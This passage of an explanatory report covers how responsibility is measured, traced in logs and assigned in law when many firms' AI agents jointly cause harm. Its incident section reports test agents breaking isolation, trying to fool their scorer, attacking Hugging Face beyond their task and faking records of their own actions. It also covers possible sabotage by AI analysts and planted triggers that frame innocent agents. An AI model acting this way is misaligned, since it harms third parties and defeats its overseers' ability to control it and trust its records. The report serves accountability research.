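The degrees in the last two columns differ because the alternatives differ. The alternative is not in the logs; it comes from a rule, a contract or a view about what a careful firm would do. Suppose the operator had assigned 40 to agent 1 and 20 to each of the others. Agent 1 then did nothing wrong on Tuesday, so its degree and share are both zero. The other three agents each have a degree and a share of 1/3. If the operator's rule had allowed all four agents to send 40, as in the original example, none of them broke it, and the case against the operator is stronger than the case against any firm.

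The answer also depends on the causal model. If agents 2, 3 and 4 copy agent 1, lowering agent 1's rate alone would have prevented the outage. Agent 1 is then a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, while each follower has a degree of 1/3. With 20 as the alternative rate, agent 1's Shapley share is 3/4 and each follower's is 1/12. The operator therefore needs to know which agents influence which others before it can divide a fine.

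Shapley shares also depend on which parties are included. The calculation divides the whole harm among those parties, so an operator that leaves itself out gets a share of zero. If we add the operator, which could have prevented the outage by itself by enforcing a cap, its share is 60% and each firm's is 10% (again with 20 as the firms' alternative). Splitting an agent also changes the shares. If firm 1 replaces its agent with two that send 20 each, and the alternative is to send nothing, the two agents' shares add up to 30% instead of 25%, although the traffic is the same. Calculating shares for firms instead of agents removes this effect, but only if the operator knows which agents belong to which firm.

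### The synergy residual

A firm that wanted to avoid responsibility could exploit the but-for test by spreading a harmful act over so many interchangeable agents that no single one matters. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. To detect it, they propose a synergy residual:

ρ = [v(all) − (sum over agents of v(agent alone))] / v(all)

Here v is the probability that removing an agent, or a group of agents, averts the harm. When all four agents send 40, removing all of them averts the outage but removing any one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. When three agents send 40 and the fourth sends 20, removing any one of the three that send 40 lowers the total to 100, which the service can handle, so ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

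Like the other measures, the residual changes if we lower an agent's rate to 20 instead of removing the agent.

| Agents' rates | Total | ρ if the alternative is removal | ρ if the alternative is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 40, 40, 40, 20 | 140 | −2 | 1 |
| 40, 40, 20, 20 | 120 | −3 | −1 |

A residual near 1 shows that the agents produced the harm together and that none could have averted it alone. A residual of zero or less generally means that at least one could have. Laundering raises the residual, so the evidence that clears each agent under the but-for test is also evidence that they caused the harm jointly.

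The residual belongs to the group as a whole and does not show how to divide the harm. A residual of −2 cannot be a fraction of the harm, and Sardianos and colleagues warn against reading 1 − ρ as the part due to individuals. They divide the harm using Shapley shares, and show that ρ times v(all) equals the sum of the differences between each agent's share and its individual effect. For four agents at 40, the sum is 4 × (1/4 − 0) = 1. For the three that can each avert the outage, it is 3 × (1/3 − 1) = −2, and the fourth agent adds nothing.

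Sardianos and colleagues have not calibrated the residual, and they acknowledge that nobody has studied how it behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others are not. For example, suppose a theft requires a password that only agent 1 has, plus help from any one of agents 2, 3 and 4, all of whom take part. Removing agent 1 prevents the theft, but removing any one of the helpers does not, so the residual is ρ = (1 − 1)/1 = 0. It would also be 0 if agent 1 had acted alone, so an investigator who relied on it would miss the three accomplices.

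### When outcomes are uncertain

Mu and Najib extend Shapley shares to agents that act at random or in an unpredictable environment. Their example is two self-driving cars approaching the same junction in snow. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails to stop 60% of the time when it brakes. The cars collide if neither stops. Both choose not to brake, so they collide.

For every group of agents, Mu and Najib calculate how likely the harm is if the group keeps its strategies and the other agents do their best to prevent it.

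| Cars that keep their choice not to brake | Lowest probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| car 1 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

A car's degree is the average of what its choice adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The degrees add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have collided even if both had braked, and no agent is held responsible for it. Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable part of the harm, that agents with equal contributions get equal degrees, and that an agent that contributes nothing gets zero.

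Car 1 has the higher degree because its brakes work better, so its choice not to use them made more difference. This seems fair if car 2's brakes are worse through bad luck. But if car 2's brakes had not worked at all, its degree would have been 0 and car 1's would have been 0.8. An owner could therefore escape responsibility by neglecting the brakes. To prevent this, the model would have to include maintenance as one of the owner's decisions. For AI agents, the equivalent decisions would be a firm's choices about testing its agent and giving it a way to stop.

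In *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Mu and Oren (2026) distinguish several types of causal responsibility and offer different ways to measure it, so even this approach gives no single agreed number.

### Agents that care about their responsibility

Mu and Najib also study agents that take their own responsibility into account. Such an agent maximises its payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ is the weight it gives to responsibility. We can apply this to the four-agent service with the same payoffs as before, a lowest rate of 20 and λ = 10.

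| Other agents that send 40 | Value of sending 40 | Value of sending 20 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| one | 1 − 10/2 = −4 | 2 | 20 |
| two | 1 − 10/3 = −2.3 | −1 | 20 |
| three | 1 − 10/4 = −1.5 | −1 | 20 |

The outage in which all four agents send 40 is no longer an equilibrium. In the only pure equilibria left, exactly one agent sends 40, and the firms earn a total of 10. Under the flat charge of 2.5 for the higher rate, all four send 20 and the firms earn a total of 8. Charging for responsibility does better because an agent pays only when there is an outage.

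But λ has to exceed 8 for this to work, whereas a flat charge only has to exceed 2, because responsibility for the outage is split four ways and each agent's penalty is a quarter of λ. With fifty agents on a proportionally larger service, λ would have to exceed 100. The penalty for joining an outage also shrinks as more agents take part, from 5 with one other agent to 2.5 with three others. An agent that had learned this would have less reason to hold back when many others were misbehaving, which is when restraint matters most.

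Mu and Najib's numerical example is less reliable. They report that the two cars reach an equilibrium when car 1 brakes 42% of the time and car 2 62.5%. However, the formulas behind these figures give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the earlier values of 0.64 and 0.24.

*CARGO* (2026) builds similar ideas into the training of cooperative driving agents. It rewards an agent for helping another agent act well or for discouraging a harmful action, and penalises it for the reverse. Separately, it calculates how much more risk the agent's action created than a safer alternative would have, and uses this avoidable risk to guide the agent's learning. Because the measure is risk, the agent can learn from a dangerous manoeuvre that happened to end well. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, similarly question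 the usual view that agents can be responsible only for events that happen. Suppose agent 1 sends 40 to the database without knowing what the others will do, and the other three happen to send 20 each. The total is 100, so there is no outage for which to divide responsibility, but agent 1 took the same risk as it would have if the service had failed.

### Cause, blame and accountability

These measures do not show whether anyone did wrong. The inquest into the barrister's death found that the marksmen had killed him but had fired lawfully, in reasonable defence of themselves or others. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the psychological theories in which a person can be causally involved in an outcome without being responsible for it, and responsible without being blameworthy. Blame also depends on whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted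 freely.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes an accident that shows how far judgements of responsibility can diverge. A driver braked at a yellow light, and a lorry behind rammed his car through the junction, breaking his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, but the car driver could have prevented the collision by driving on. If being responsible means that one could have prevented the outcome, only the car driver is responsible, even though he obeyed the law. The result changes if the analysis starts a minute earlier, when the lorry driver could have kept a greater distance.

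The paper takes its definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated the principle to reject it. In his counterexample, a man chooses to do something, unaware that someone else would have made him do it if he had hesitated. He could not have done otherwise, yet we still hold him responsible. A firm that deliberately overloads a service is in a similar position if other firms would have brought it down anyway.

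Chockler and Halpern measure blame by averaging an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. Suppose firm 1 thought it equally likely that the other three agents would all send 20 or all send 40. In the first case, its 40 does no harm, so its degree of responsibility is 0. In the second, its degree is 1/3 if it should have sent 20. Its blame is the average, 1/6. A drawback is that a firm can lower its blame by never finding out what the others do.

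Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, avoid this by asking what a reasonably informed party in the firm's role should have foreseen. They make each party's responsibility proportional to its causal contribution if the harm was foreseeable, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring. But Hu and colleagues define causal contribution as the difference that removing one party would make. With four agents at 40, removing any one makes no difference, so the institutions bear all the responsibility. With three agents at 40, removing any one would prevent the harm, so every firm bears some responsibility. Adding a fourth careless firm would therefore clear the other three. The paper includes a rule that complexity must not erase a real contribution,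 but the rule applies only to parties whose measured contribution is above zero. Measuring contribution with Shapley shares would fix this.

Accountability is a further step, in which somebody has to explain the harm, repair it or pay for it. An AI agent cannot pay, so accountability falls to its principal or another firm. Sardianos and colleagues report causes, responsibility and accountability separately. They pass accountability from each agent to the person or firm it acted for, weighted by how foreseeable the harm was and who could have intervened. A firm may therefore be accountable for an agent's act that none of its staff intended.

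In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Both are harder to judge with populations of AI agents, because the contributions may be thousands of small acts by nearly identical programs, and the people behind them may not have known that the other agents existed.

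### How people assign responsibility

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters whether the formal measures agree with it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. In the first study, 50 participants rated both parties from 0 to 100 and gave the AI 80.4 for causing the loss and the user 42.2, even though the user had started the chain of events.

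A second study with about 160 participants varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both the goal and the hacking | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 |

Participants also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user ordered the hacking, these ratings did not differ significantly between the AI and the user, yet participants rated the user about 20 points higher as a cause. A measure based only on what would have happened without each party cannot explain that gap. Participants seem to have given more weight to whichever party acted freely and knowingly.

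Two further results are hard to reconcile with the formal measures. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause even when both had performed the same act, whereas the formal measures would give the same number whoever performed it. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not those for the AI. If each party is necessary for the harm, adding a third lowers both of the original Shapley shares from 1/2 to 1/3. However, Carro and Lagnado did not set out to test such measures, and their stories involve a chain of a few parties rather than many similar agents.

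Lagnado and colleagues propose a model that comes closer to intuition by combining two quantities. Pivotality is how near an agent was to making a difference, as in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Criticality is how important the agent seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. An agent that holds the only key to a system is more critical than one of ten with the same key. Lagnado and colleagues report that the model accounts for the results of earlier experiments and of a new one that varied both quantities. However, Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues, which compared formal models with people's judgements of sequential decisions and found that no measure consistently matched those judgements.

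When a formula disagrees with people's judgments of blame, the formula may be fairer, for example if people blame a human more than an AI system for the same act. But an operator that used a formula to divide fines would have to defend the result to firms and courts that see the case differently, so it should agree on the formula with the firms before any harm occurs.

### The difficulty of computing an answer

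For four interchangeable agents, we can work out every measure by hand. In general, the number of groups to check doubles with each additional agent. Calculating one agent's exact Shapley share among fifty non-interchangeable agents would require checking more than 500 trillion groups of the others. Mu and Najib prove that computing their degrees takes only a modest amount of memory, but the time required can still grow exponentially.

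An operator can estimate Shapley shares by sampling random orders of the agents. With 10,000 orders, an estimate of a share of 1/4 is usually within one percentage point of the true value. But each order may require many simulated runs, and if the agents behave randomly, the operator must repeat those runs to estimate each probability.

Finding actual causes is harder to approximate, because a search that misses the one combination that matters gives the wrong answer. The problem is NP-complete for a single variable under the modified definition, so no known method is fast in every case. It is probably harder still under the original definition. *AUDITA* checks every combination within a limited slice of an incident and measures how wide the slice can be before the search takes too long. Sardianos and colleagues limit the number of facts the search may hold fixed. If the search finds nothing,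 they report that it found no cause within that limit and do not treat this as clearing the agent.

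## Reconstructing what happened from agent records

Investigators must establish who did what, and in what order, before anyone can divide responsibility for a harm. For Tuesday's outage, we assumed the operator had complete records. In a real incident, investigators have to work from logs that belong to several firms and may contain gaps, errors or forgeries.

### From a harm to a finding

The investigator first collects the records, before anyone deletes them. The operator's log contains every request to the database, but only the firms have their agents' instructions, messages and model outputs. Hu and colleagues argue that existing records are too coarse for investigating joint harms because their designers were thinking of failures in single components.

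The next step is to establish who produced each entry and in what order. Suppose agent 1 raises its rate at 14:00:00 and agent 2 follows five seconds later. If firm 1's clock is ten seconds fast, its log records agent 1's increase at 14:00:10, so agent 2 seems to have moved first. Clocks matter less if agent 2's entry refers to the message it acted on, because an agent cannot refer to a message that does not exist yet.

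The investigator then draws a graph of possible influence, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output reached the second before the second acted.

To test a hypothesis, the investigator replays the incident with one element changed, such as agent 1's rate. The other agents start from the same instructions and receive the same outside data. The replay shows whether they would have followed agent 1 and whether the service would have stayed up. One replay is rarely enough because language models can respond differently to the same input. The final report should give the share of replays in which the harm did not occur, with its margin of error, and list any missing records and untested explanations.

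### The Who&When benchmark

Reading logs by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it instead. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed, general-purpose team of five agents.

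Three experts labelled each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the experts labelled the earliest one. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until the model found an error, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. On the Magentic-One logs, the best step accuracy was only 8.77%. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, finding the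 agent is easier because the same agent usually acts several times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

*AUDITA* reruns the three methods on the same logs with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. It also tests a reduced version of its own system that only reads the logs.

| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
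| Step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeated halving | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| *AUDITA*, log only | 40.8% | 32.1% |

These figures are roughly comparable with the original ones, but the match may not be exact because Zhang and colleagues averaged over runs in which the model knew the correct answer to the task and runs in which it didn't. The best step accuracy has more than doubled, but no method identified the responsible agent more often than in 2025.

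Newer methods are harder to rank. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than competing methods on both parts of Who&When, but its method names the agent less accurately on some of the longer logs. *DeFA* (2026) combines the two parts into one score and adds 300 logs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, in which some failures have several acceptable answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses its own logs and labels, and gives a separate score that accepts near misses. Scores from these works can therefore be compared only if the logs, labels and scoring rule are the same. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes another approach, AgenTracer, which trains a small model on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps.

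### Failures without a single culprit

Even a perfect score on Who&When would be of limited use for joint failures, because each log has only one labelled culprit. Suppose the four agents at the database set their rates one after another, all at 40. Correcting any one rate alone would not prevent the outage, so no single error is decisive. But Zhang and colleagues' definition also corrects the steps that follow, so correcting agent 1's rate brings all four rates down to 20 and the service stays up. Agent 1 therefore gets all the blame because it acted first, although the other three made the same error.

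A single label also leaves out failures to intervene. According to *AUDITA*, in 58.7% of the Who&When logs an agent with a supervising role, such as a verifier, stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. The figure is based on role names, so it does not show how many of these agents could have caught the error.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to contribute to one failure and grades the explanation for each. This fits joint failures better, but an investigator still needs to know whether the log is genuine and how much each step mattered.

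### Signed messages and checked effects

Du and Chen designed *AUDITA* to answer both questions. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key. In each message, the agent also identifies the earlier messages it acted on and states the intended effect, such as deleting a table. A recorder collects the messages in fixed time windows and computes a fingerprint of each window, a short code that changes if anyone alters a message. Each fingerprint also depends on the previous one. If every firm holds a copy of the fingerprints, no firm can rewrite the record unnoticed.

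After a harm, the system follows the references backwards to find every message that might have led to it. It then checks whether each command took effect. In the earlier example of the deleted table, agent 2's command came too late to take effect, so the system discards it as a cause. The system assigns each remaining command a degree of responsibility, and reports it as a cause only if the harm is less likely in a replay without it.

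If records are missing, the result is a range. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each sent 40 requests a second during the outage, but agent 4's record is missing and nobody recorded the total. If agent 4 also sent 40 a second, agent 1's degree of responsibility is 1/2, where the alternative for each agent is to send nothing. If agent 4 sent nothing, stopping agent 1 alone would have kept the service up, so agent 1's degree is 1. The system would report a range from 1/2 to 1 and identify agent 4's record as the missing one.

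### Experiments with AUDITA

Du and Chen first tested the system on a team of language models that solved school maths problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen introduced faults on purpose and compared each method's degrees of responsibility with the correct ones. The table gives the sum of the differences, so lower is better.

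| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one element at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| *AUDITA*, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| *AUDITA*, without them | 0.159 |

The comparison favours AUDITA because the correct degrees come from AUDITA's own definition of responsibility. Shapley shares must add up to 1, but these degrees need not, so even perfectly calculated shares would often count as errors. Shapley shares were still closer to the correct degrees with the smallest language model, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111 for AUDITA.

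Between 95% and 98% of the failures in this experiment had joint causes, meaning that both a solver and the aggregator were at fault. The share is so high partly because Du and Chen gave the aggregator a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented most failures.

The second experiment used a simulated factory, with accidents modelled on 42 public records of robot accidents. AUDITA made no errors in 300 cases of each of the five accident types. The correct answers came from rerunning the simulated accidents, so this result mainly shows that the software does what its designers intended.

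Du and Chen asked language models who caused accidents for which nobody was responsible. The models named a culprit every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a worker was hurt because one party had not sent a required command to halt. When the prompt did not list that party as a candidate, the models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. An operator that asks a language model who caused an outage should therefore expect it to name someone even if nobody was responsible.

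Du and Chen also tampered with the records. Forged entries led to a false finding against an innocent party in all 450 tests when the record was unsigned, but changed nothing when it was signed. Deleting signed records made the ranges wider, but they included the correct degree in all 450 tests.

### Involvement without culpability

Signatures do not stop one agent from making another agent a cause of harm. Suppose firm 1 programs its agent to delete a table if agent 2 has posted its routine daily report, and to behave normally otherwise. If the events are replayed without the report, firm 1's agent does not delete the table. The report is therefore a genuine cause of the deletion, even though agent 2 did nothing wrong.

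*AUDITA* therefore separates causal involvement from culpability. An agent is involved if its conduct made a difference to the harm. It is culpable only if its own signed record also shows that it broke a duty registered beforehand. In 600 simulated attacks of this sort, the victim's degree of involvement always rose to 1, but the system never found the victim culpable and always named the attacker. The system can also report when an agent broke a duty but the breach made no difference to the harm.

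Culpability depends on which duties somebody has registered. All four agents were involved in Tuesday's outage, but they were culpable only if the operator's rule limited them to 20. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct in their simulations, the culpability finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

An agent can also follow every duty and still make an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that no standard based on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and identify every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. AUDITA clears the agent that made an honest mistake, which seems reasonable for assigning blame. That verdict is less useful to a firm that wants to know which agent to repair, so the firm should also look at involvement.

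### Three assumptions

The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and agents from different firms will often violate at least one of them.

- **Exact replay.** The firms must run fixed versions of their models and replay requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several at once slightly changes the arithmetic. With models that a provider hosts and may update, a replay gives only a statistical estimate.
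- **No influence outside the record.** Agents may affect one another only through recorded messages. The agents at the database violate this if one of them slows down because another's traffic has delayed its answers. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the system lost 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not assign too much to anyone.
- **No stolen keys.** If somebody steals firm 1's key, they can sign messages that the record attributes to firm 1.

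Computing time also limits the system, because it doubles with every additional candidate cause. The system can handle about eight candidates in a second. If the doubling continues, twenty would take over an hour and thirty about seven weeks. Du and Chen have not tested the system on physical robots or on agents in commercial use.

### Recording outside the agents' reach

AUDITA relies on agents to state which messages they acted on. Sardianos and colleagues criticise existing designs for letting the agents under investigation produce the evidence. Their own design, HANSARD, takes over the recording from the agents. It makes a record whenever an agent calls its language model, uses a tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates a task, and an agent can hardly act without doing at least one of these.

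Separate programs, called witnesses, record what happens on each channel. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware and follow no instructions in the text they record. Each witness numbers the entries on a channel, so an investigator who finds entries 41, 42 and 44 knows that entry 43 is missing, even if nobody has altered the others. Witnesses also record an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, but this does not count as evidence of a cause, because language models' stated reasons often differ from what determined their output.

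Before its agents start work, a firm would publish a signed list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not record. It would also specify what it will save for replays. After a harm, an investigator may claim only what the available evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary log | a hypothesis |
| Sealed log with proof that no entries are missing | a description of the recorded events |
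| Sealed log and replays | a claim about what caused the harm |
| The same, with independent witnesses at another organisation | a claim that names a responsible party |

HANSARD would also raise alarms while the agents are running, for example when an entry is missing or when responsibility for a pending action is spread across many interchangeable agents. The second kind of alarm would often be false, because firms also run interchangeable agents as backups.

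Nobody has shown that the design works. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments. They acknowledge that recording and replay might require too many resources at normal traffic volumes, and that witnesses cannot monitor channels they aren't connected to. They regard the question of when a replay is valid as the largest gap.

### The Hugging Face incident

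In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

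Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. One agent set up the main message board to ask for help. Another, which had the same task, began dividing the work among hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and many recipients passed parts of their work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents used commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but conflicts still occurred. Some agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments that would help the group.

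The attack grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Removing any one agent might have changed little, since agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one and other coordinators became more active during the attack. If so, the but-for test would clear most or all of the 700 agents, just as it clears the four at the database.

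### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning but not the times of individual actions. They estimated these times and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To test whether the data was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. Agents had also exchanged some information outside the board.

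In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more convincing fakes. Sardianos and colleagues want to prevent such faking by keeping the recording out of the agents' reach.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The copies made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect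 sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change.

OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model, so the investigators could not query it or replay the behaviour of most of the agents. Their report is therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on which changes would have prevented the attack. Its account of the agents' motives relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which HANSARD would not count as evidence of a cause. That rule seems too strict here, because the agents' messages and actions mostly fit the same explanation, but a transcript with faked entries is a reason for caution.

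OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face's systems took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. There had been earlier signs. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using an improvised message board in May, and an alert on 27 June led responders to a similar board, but they decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI ran all the agents and could read their transcripts, so divided ownership did not cause the delay, and better records would have helped only if somebody had recognised what they showed.

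The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions too, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Identity across firms

A log is of little use if nobody can tell which agent, or whose agent, made an entry. In May 2026, many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for an internal service, so the login did not identify which agent was using it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. On the message board, the agents used names they had chosen, and the investigators had to match messages with transcripts to find out which agent had written each one.

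When agents from different firms interact, nobody may have all the transcripts. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in use traces an agent's authority back to the person who granted it. They also find that the Model Context Protocol, commonly used to connect agents to tools, has no audit function, and that Agent2Agent, commonly used to connect agents to one another, provides only an identifier that links related messages.

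Signatures help identify who sent a message, but how precisely depends on who holds the keys. If a firm's fifty agents share a key, a signature shows that the firm is answerable but not which agent acted. If each agent has its own key, an investigator can tell the agents apart but also needs a reliable list linking each key to a firm. The firm's name is enough for an operator to divide a fine, but to replay the incident, the operator has to know which agent sent each message.

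### Privacy and cost

Agents' records can contain customers' data, private instructions and trade secrets, so firms will be reluctant to share them. Under Sardianos and colleagues' design, each organisation would publish only fingerprints of its records and disclose the contents when a legal process required it. Anyone could then check that the disclosed records matched the published fingerprints. Short messages need extra protection. If a rival knows that a message says either "20" or "40", it can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches the published fingerprint. Adding a secret random number to each message before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

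Fingerprints also take up much less space than full records. With five busy hours a day, the four agents at the database send about 8.4 million requests daily. At 2 kilobytes per record, that is about 17 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes in six months. One 32-byte fingerprint a minute takes up 46 kilobytes a day. Firms could therefore keep fingerprints for years after they delete the records. But a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted record, so fingerprints help only if somebody else has a copy of the record or the dispute starts before the firm deletes it.

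Analysing the records can cost far more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. If a shared database went down, an investigation on that scale could easily cost more than the damage from the outage. The operator could reduce the cost by agreeing on a common record format with the firms and saving what is needed for a replay. It would also have to make record-keeping a condition of access, because a firm that keeps no records saves money and leaves less evidence against itself.

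## Liability and reporting when several firms' agents are involved

Even when a harm has been fully reconstructed, it may still be unclear who has to pay for it. Whoever suffered the loss has to choose which firms to sue, show that those firms meet a legal test for liability, and obtain records that the firms hold.

Suppose an importer uses firm X's agent to look after a shipment of frozen fish. X's agent delegates the monitoring to firm Y's agent, which gets temperature readings from firm Z's agent. Z's agent reports once an hour. Y's agent waits another hour before it treats a high reading as real, because sensors often give false alarms. X's agent then needs 30 minutes to have the fish moved. One night the cooling fails just after a report, so the fish goes without cooling for 150 minutes. It spoils after 135, and the importer loses $90,000.

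Each agent behaved as documented. If any one of them had acted without delay, the fish would have survived, so all three are but-for causes of the loss. But causing a loss is rarely enough to make a firm liable.

The importer's simplest claim is probably against X for breach of contract, but X's terms may limit what X owes. The importer has no contract with Y or Z, and its other claims require more proof.

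| Claim | Against | What the importer must prove | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | any of the three firms | carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | what the firm knew, tested and permitted |
| Defective product | whoever made or assembled the product | a defect that caused the loss | designs, software versions, logs |
| Employer's liability | the firm that runs the agent | a wrongful act by the agent in the course of its work | the agent's instructions and actions |

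### Negligence

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. X is the easiest firm to accuse of negligence, because it knew how long the fish could survive and could have asked Y and Z about their delays. Y could reply that an hour's wait is sensible for most cargo and that nobody told it about the fish.

X might argue that no employee ever saw the combination because its agent picked Y's agent while running. But a firm that lets its agent recruit any other agent without checks may be careless even if it could not have predicted which one the agent would choose.

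Reed and colleagues explain why a firm that uses AI may not know about a risk created further up its supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware of the risk themselves, or the risk may arise only when their technologies interact. The importer's loss arose from such an interaction, which makes it hard to show that Y or Z should have foreseen it.

The database's users would have a harder case. Each of the four firms can say that the service would have failed even without its agent. Many American courts would still accept a firm's act as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, an idea that the NESS test makes more precise. But courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the only losses most users would suffer from an outage.

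### Defective products and their components

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it does, the importer still has to show that one of the three agents was defective, and none has an obvious defect.

The component parts doctrine makes this harder. The supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Y and Z could both rely on this. The importer would have to argue that X assembled a larger product from the three agents, and that this product was defective because it took 150 minutes to react when the goods last only 135. Srinivasan, a law student, objects in a blog post on multi-agent liability that the doctrine assumes fixed components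 chosen in advance. If X's agent chose the others during the task, X's developers never specified the product that a court would be asked to find defective.

Sound components can be dangerous in combination. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Mila research institute, cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse, so a court could hold the person who combined the models responsible, whereas nobody in the importer's case meant any harm.

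### Employers and contractors

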